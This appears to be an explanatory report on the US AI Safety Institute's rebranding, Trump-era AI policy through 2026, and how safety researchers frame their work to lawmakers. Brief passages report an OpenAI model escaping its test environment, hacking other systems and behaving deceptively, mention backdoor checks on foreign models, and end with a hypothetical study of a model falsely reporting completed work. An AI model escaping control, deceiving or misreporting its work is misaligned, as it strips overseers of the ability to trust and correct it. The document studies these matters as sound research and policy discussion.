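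Much of CAISI's new work concerned other countries. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI, and check adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways in) and covert malicious behaviour. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. AISI, by contrast, had hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in November 2024.

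The list omits fairness, misinformation and the labelling of AI-made content. It also omits whether models might become deceptive as they advance, a question of more interest to alignment researchers that was part of AISI's remit under Biden. Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

Very different observers thought that little had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the centre's main role "appears to be more or less the same". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, objected in *Initiative #7* (2025) that the administration had "simply rebranded" AISI instead of dismantling it.

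### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of policy recommendations, along with the order on "woke AI" and two other orders. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises them. The plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The 2023 framework did include guidance to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risk, so the objection about DEI had a basis in the text. The White House did not ask NIST to delete "harmful bias", which the framework treats as a basic concern. NIST's general page on AI, since retitled *Super intelligence*, still listed the framework at the end of September 2026.

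The plan was also more favourable to alignment research than Lutnick's list had been. It called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (limiting what a model can do if it misbehaves) and resistance to attack. The stated reason was that military commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI also want this work done.

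The White House wanted CAISI to work with American developers to test their leading models for national security risks, and to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. Jordan's staff had warned against federal officials judging what a model says about politics. CAISI was doing that, though it was judging foreign products and did not ask anyone to change an answer.

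### The consortium and the June 2026 order

AISI's consortium of partners kept its old name for almost a year after the institute was renamed. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. The change carried out a recommendation in the Action Plan, according to FedScoop.

Members also had to sign an amended agreement that restricts what they say in public about the consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, gives members a short approved statement supporting "innovative and secure" AI and tells them to make no further statements. They may repost NIST's announcements, but must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance. Agencies often restrict how partners use their name, partly to prevent false claims of endorsement, but a university that joins to influence how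 the government measures AI risk gives up some freedom to describe its work there.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal review of advanced models before release. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The final order calls for up to 30 days of access, down from the 90 days that Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported in an earlier draft.

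Under Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government first develops classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. Trump did not mention CAISI in the order and gave NIST only a consulting role.

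This is hard to reconcile with the committee's position the previous year. The committee had complained that AISI's early access to models made officials gatekeepers and that companies weren't really free to refuse. Both complaints apply to the 2026 order too. A developer might well have hesitated to refuse, since Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products only three months before he signed the order.

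In the order's favour, it covers only hacking ability, which is much easier to define than "harmful bias", and does not mention opinions or misinformation. Trump also ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). But AISI had published some of its test results, so critics could check them for signs of censorship, which outsiders can't do with classified tests.

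### "Super intelligence" and the administration's position on risk

The administration changed its vocabulary again in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", as NASA explains in *What is Super Intelligence?*, an introduction to AI that Friesen wrote in 2024 and the agency has since retitled. Federal bodies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and CAISI became CAISSI. NASA's leaders pressed staff to speed up the changes, according to internal documents and recordings described in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026).

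Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. AI researchers also already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and much of the worry about losing control concerns such systems. In a federal document, though, "SI risk" may now mean the risk from an ordinary chatbot.

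Trump's statements about AI's dangers shifted over the same months. On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that he had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering. Later that month, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He then created a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

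As of December 2026, the administration accepts that AI carries serious risks, treats them mainly as matters of national security, and relies on voluntary cooperation to manage them. It has not said how it will check that companies keep to the September pact. On its public website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it presents AI as a race and describes Trump's 2026 work on advanced models as "frontier security".

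### How much of the work survived

The best evidence that AISI's technical safety work continued under a security label is DualChem, a chemistry test. Scale AI, one of the sixteen companies that received Jordan's letters, agreed in February 2025 to develop evaluations with AISI, and published DualChem in October 2026, after the institute had been renamed twice. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and measures how much a model would help a novice. Scale tried it on about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find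 them.

NIST restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security in 2026, so the group had apparently stopped before then. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's latest bill, which would write CAISI into law.

Fairness and misinformation did much worse. NIST took them out of the partner agreement, Lutnick left them off CAISI's list, and none of the consortium's six task groups is explicitly about treating the public fairly. One group studies bias and misinformation with the intelligence agencies' research arm, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. Another works on ways to assess AI's risks and impacts in general and could perhaps take up some of the older questions.

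The evidence on staff is less clear. In February 2025 Axios reported that the administration was targeting AISI in its mass firing of probationary employees. Most of AISI's staff were probationary because the institute was new, so the firings may have had nothing to do with what they worked on. WIRED counted dozens of dismissals across NIST but gave no figure for AISI. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since filled in. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the centre survive, but it did not bring stability or much money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

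The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models behaved, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and funding. The centre still publishes on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives its user. The guide may help others design better tests, but it can't replace the centre's own results on the models that people are using.

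## How safety researchers describe their work to Congress and the administration

NIST could put new vocabulary into an agreement and ask its partners to sign it, but researchers who brief a congressional office choose their own words. Safety researchers were arguing about how to present their work before Trump returned to office. Some describe it as security or as a way to compete with China, some appeal to conservative values, and others keep the term "AI safety" but want it to cover less. Researchers who study bias have a harder problem, because the administration objects to their subject as well as to its name.

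### Security, reliability and China

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, spent months pitching to Republican lawmakers before the November 2024 election. Its staff describe the effort in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They met representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers, and began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about a model's internals. Then they discussed security flaws at leading laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They made specific requests only after listeners had absorbed this, and they say some listeners then proposed remedies themselves, including more money for AISI.

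AE Studio argued that alignment makes AI more useful as well as safer, so the United States can fund it without slowing AI development and stay ahead of China. This argument depends on unfinished research, and the staff concede that many of their ideas are more plausible if researchers find alignment methods that also make models more capable. If a safety measure slows development, a lawmaker who supported it to stay ahead of China has a reason to drop it. AE Studio's staff disclose that the company does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund.

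The security part of the pitch suits the administration, whose AI policy was "squarely focused on cybersecurity and national security" by June 2026, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). But "security" usually implies an attacker, and there is none when a model misreports its own work without any prompting. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was happy to accept the new word in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* but warned against covering misuse alone, which it compared to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it works. The group preferred to talk about reliability, and gave malfunctions in water systems, electricity grids and financial markets as examples.

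### Appeals to conservative values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative, told the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025 that superintelligent AI would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and called for a worldwide halt to its development. He spent little time on extinction because he had found that many people think it too speculative or too distant. Most of the talk covered what he expected if humanity survived, including permanent unemployment and AI tutors teaching children the values of San Francisco.

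Miller said afterwards that he got good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media. But in the talk he also compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and urged his listeners to treat the people building superintelligence as traitors. A researcher would probably not repeat that to a Democratic office or to a colleague at an AI company. A reader who welcomed the talk asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and said that pretending to would be manipulative. Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he didn't mind modest genetic selection. He said he objected to people who are hostile to religion or would welcome humanity's replacement.

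Few safety researchers could give such a talk sincerely. In a 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), fewer than 2% identified as conservative. AE Studio's staff advised against faking allegiance and said the field needed more genuine conservatives.

### Keeping the term "AI safety"

Other researchers would rather keep the name "AI safety" but apply it to fewer problems. Albergotti (2024) reported on this argument in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, a year before Jordan's letters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told him that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommended naming the specific concern,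 such as deepfakes. A person who attended a meeting of a federal advisory committee worried that if "safety" included content moderation, it would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history. She told Albergotti that AI safety had always been broad and that Britain had tried to narrow it in 2023. She also said that several of the broader issues, including young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, had some support in both parties.

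Yudkowsky's distinction is clearer, and the worry about "woke AI" proved accurate. But a narrower definition helps only if opponents accept it, and Cruz's letter about GovAI suggests that some won't. The term "AI safety" is still usable among Republicans, though. Public First Action, which the Washington Examiner calls an AI safety group in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, is spending $15 million to support Republicans who back guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton.

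### Defending bias research as science

In April 2025 Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, defended bias research by describing what it measures. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its answers to the other varieties were 9% worse on comprehension, 25% worse on demeaning content and 15% worse on condescension than its answers to standard American and British English. In another study, women appeared in 16% of the pictures of financial analysts that image models generated, although they hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States.

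An official who cares about accuracy should find the second result troubling, whatever their politics. However, measurement can't determine what the remedy should be. Making the pictures match the workforce corrects an error, but aiming for half women applies a view about fairness, and Executive Order 14319 counts the manipulation of sexual representation as DEI. Smith, whose recommendations were for state leaders, also wrote that calling fairness research "ideological" is itself an ideological stance. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade an official who has just called the research ideological.

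### Does relabelling mislead people?

One objection to these strategies is that they hide what researchers believe. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said many helpful things in testimony to Congress but "emphasized lesser concerns" and passed up chances to tell members how serious the situation was. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does this deliberately and that it is a mistake.

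Defenders of this approach reply that everyone chooses what to emphasize, and that an official with ten minutes and responsibility for power grids needs to hear about power grids. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar argument about speaking to the public, and maintains that starting with another topic doesn't make the risk any smaller. This defense seems right as long as the omitted part wouldn't change the listener's decision. A lawmaker who supports alignment research because it won't slow American companies would surely want to know if the researchers expect to ask for a slowdown later.

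The other objection is that safety researchers protect themselves in a way that harms colleagues who study fairness. AE Studio's staff contrasted their approach with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke", which adopts both the critics' label and their judgement. Yudkowsky could answer that separate names let researchers in each field make their own case. But a researcher can say "this project does not study fairness" without suggesting that fairness research is unserious.

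*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of four AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022, shows how changing the way a bill is promoted can lead to changes in the bill itself. In Idaho, a Republican's bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so supporters began to emphasise transparency instead. The sponsors removed the bias requirement, and the legislature unanimously passed the bill, which gave Idahoans the right to inspect the tools.

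The same pattern appeared in Illinois and Colorado. Illinois's 2019 law on AI in job interviews required only notice and consent, and it passed with support from both parties, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some of the Republicans who had voted against it supported limits on facial recognition, after six academics testified in favour. Racial discrimination was one of several concerns in that debate.

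Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning pursuing a policy in whichever existing area has the most favorable politics. Presenting alignment as national security is one example. They also surveyed legislators in 44 states and found that Republicans and Democrats were equally willing to consult academics on the ethics of AI and on security. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted took part, and both the survey and the laws date from before ChatGPT made AI a prominent national issue. They also warn that agreement on mild measures can hide disagreement about stronger ones.

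### What polls and message tests found

Ordinary Republicans are about as worried about AI as Democrats. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The parties differ on whom they trust to regulate it. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were about 33% and 54%, so citing European law as a model is probably a poor way to open a conversation with a Republican.

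The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested wording more directly, in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Across eight versions of a question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Security testing was more popular with Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%), while a formal review before release drew 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. Security language may therefore lose support among Democrats without gaining much among Republicans. The survey can't isolate the effect of wording, however, because the questions also described different policies and answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated centres to regulated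 ones.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared the appeal of different AI subjects rather than policies. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity) ranked last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method only ranks messages against each other, so one that comes last may still persuade people.

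*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, gives a more hopeful picture of how people respond to talk about catastrophe. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Both sides then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

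The two studies reached different conclusions about whether such risks can move the public, but they also tested different things. Trippenbach and colleagues compared single sentences with each other, while Engagious used a long script that began with jobs and harm to children before reaching catastrophe. The 2025 respondents answered before the incident. How much of the August improvement came from the incident is unclear, because the firm also changed other parts of the script, and it does not say how many people took part. Both results are consistent with opening on something familiar and then giving evidence for the larger risk. Conservatives in the dial tests also preferred specific measures, such as a way to turn a model off in a crisis, to "more regulation".

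All of these studies tested the public rather than congressional staff, who may respond very differently. Members of Congress are more divided than voters. In 2026, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. She classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Her method was subjective, and a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after she asked members to check their placement.

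Researchers can learn as much from individual members' remarks as from a poll. At a House roundtable in April 2026, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might, on "moral" grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A researcher who tells McGuire that alignment gives models good values could alarm him, but one who explains that it makes models do what their developers intend probably wouldn't.

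### Have researchers changed their wording?

There is little direct evidence that researchers changed how they describe their work. AE Studio's staff say their main message "evolved" towards the need for conservative leadership on alignment, but this is a first-hand account from one organisation. Mowshowitz's complaint about Clark is one critic's reading of one hearing. The evidence about institutions is better. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the government said the work would stay the same, but Politico noticed changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's Paris speech.

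Researchers had a motive to change how they described their work. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that National Science Foundation staff were checking grants against a list of words that included "bias" and "women". Applicants who knew about the list might have avoided those words, but the list doesn't show how many did, or whether they also changed their research.

### From "woke" to "regulatory capture"

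A researcher who avoids every word that sounds progressive can still be accused of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. That month he also accused the company of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through states run by Democrats, 404 Media reported in *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*.

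Amodei rejected the accusations and stressed his agreement with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Trump still called Anthropic "woke" when he banned it four months later.

By late 2026 Sacks's objection was mainly about costs. On November 30 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called this regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already answered the general charge of regulatory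 capture in August, when he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies.

Sacks's objection depends on whom the rules cover, so researchers can't answer it with better wording. Exempting small developers would address much of it. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and rules covering those models would impose the costs Sacks describes. Sacks was criticising a company, but academics who get funding or access to models from a large developer should expect the same criticism.

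Events may also matter more than how researchers describe their work. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House became interested in safety standards after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding ways to hack software. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use the model.

### One project in three versions

The following example is the author's own. A laboratory wants to know whether a model deceives its operator. Researchers ask the model to check 200 invoices and report back, but they leave out 20 of the files, so it can't finish. They then compare its report with a log of what it did and count how often it says that it checked all 200. They could describe the project to an official in any of these ways:

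- Alignment: "We study whether advanced AI feeds misinformation to its overseers, an early sign of losing control."
- Competition: "We protect American forces from AI sabotage so that the United States can beat China."
- Reliability: "We measure how often AI reports work it did not do, so that agencies know when to check."

The alignment version gives the researchers' real reason for caring, but it claims too much, since a false report about invoices is far from a loss of control. It also contains the word "misinformation", so if the researchers had sent it to AISI in 2024, it would have matched Alliance Defending Freedom's records request, and someone skimming the results could have thought the project was about online speech. "False reports" would be clearer and would not have matched, and a researcher could say the rest of the sentence to either party.

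The competition version is inaccurate, because the project involves no soldiers, no sabotage and no Chinese models. It would also look bad next to the researchers' other emails, which Congress might obtain from a company, as Jordan tried to do in March 2025. If one of the researchers had written "use the China version for the Republicans", a reader would reasonably wonder whether they had told Democrats something different.

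The reliability version describes what the researchers measure, contains none of the searched terms, and can be used with both parties. A vendor could also put the result in the model card that agencies now have to request. But this version leaves out the larger worry. If the researchers chose the project because they fear that more capable models will mislead the people trying to correct them, they should add a sentence saying so.

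None of the versions uses the word "deceive". The count alone would not justify it, because the model might not have detected that files were missing. The researchers would first need to look for runs in which the model recorded the missing files in its working notes and then reported to the operator that it had checked everything.
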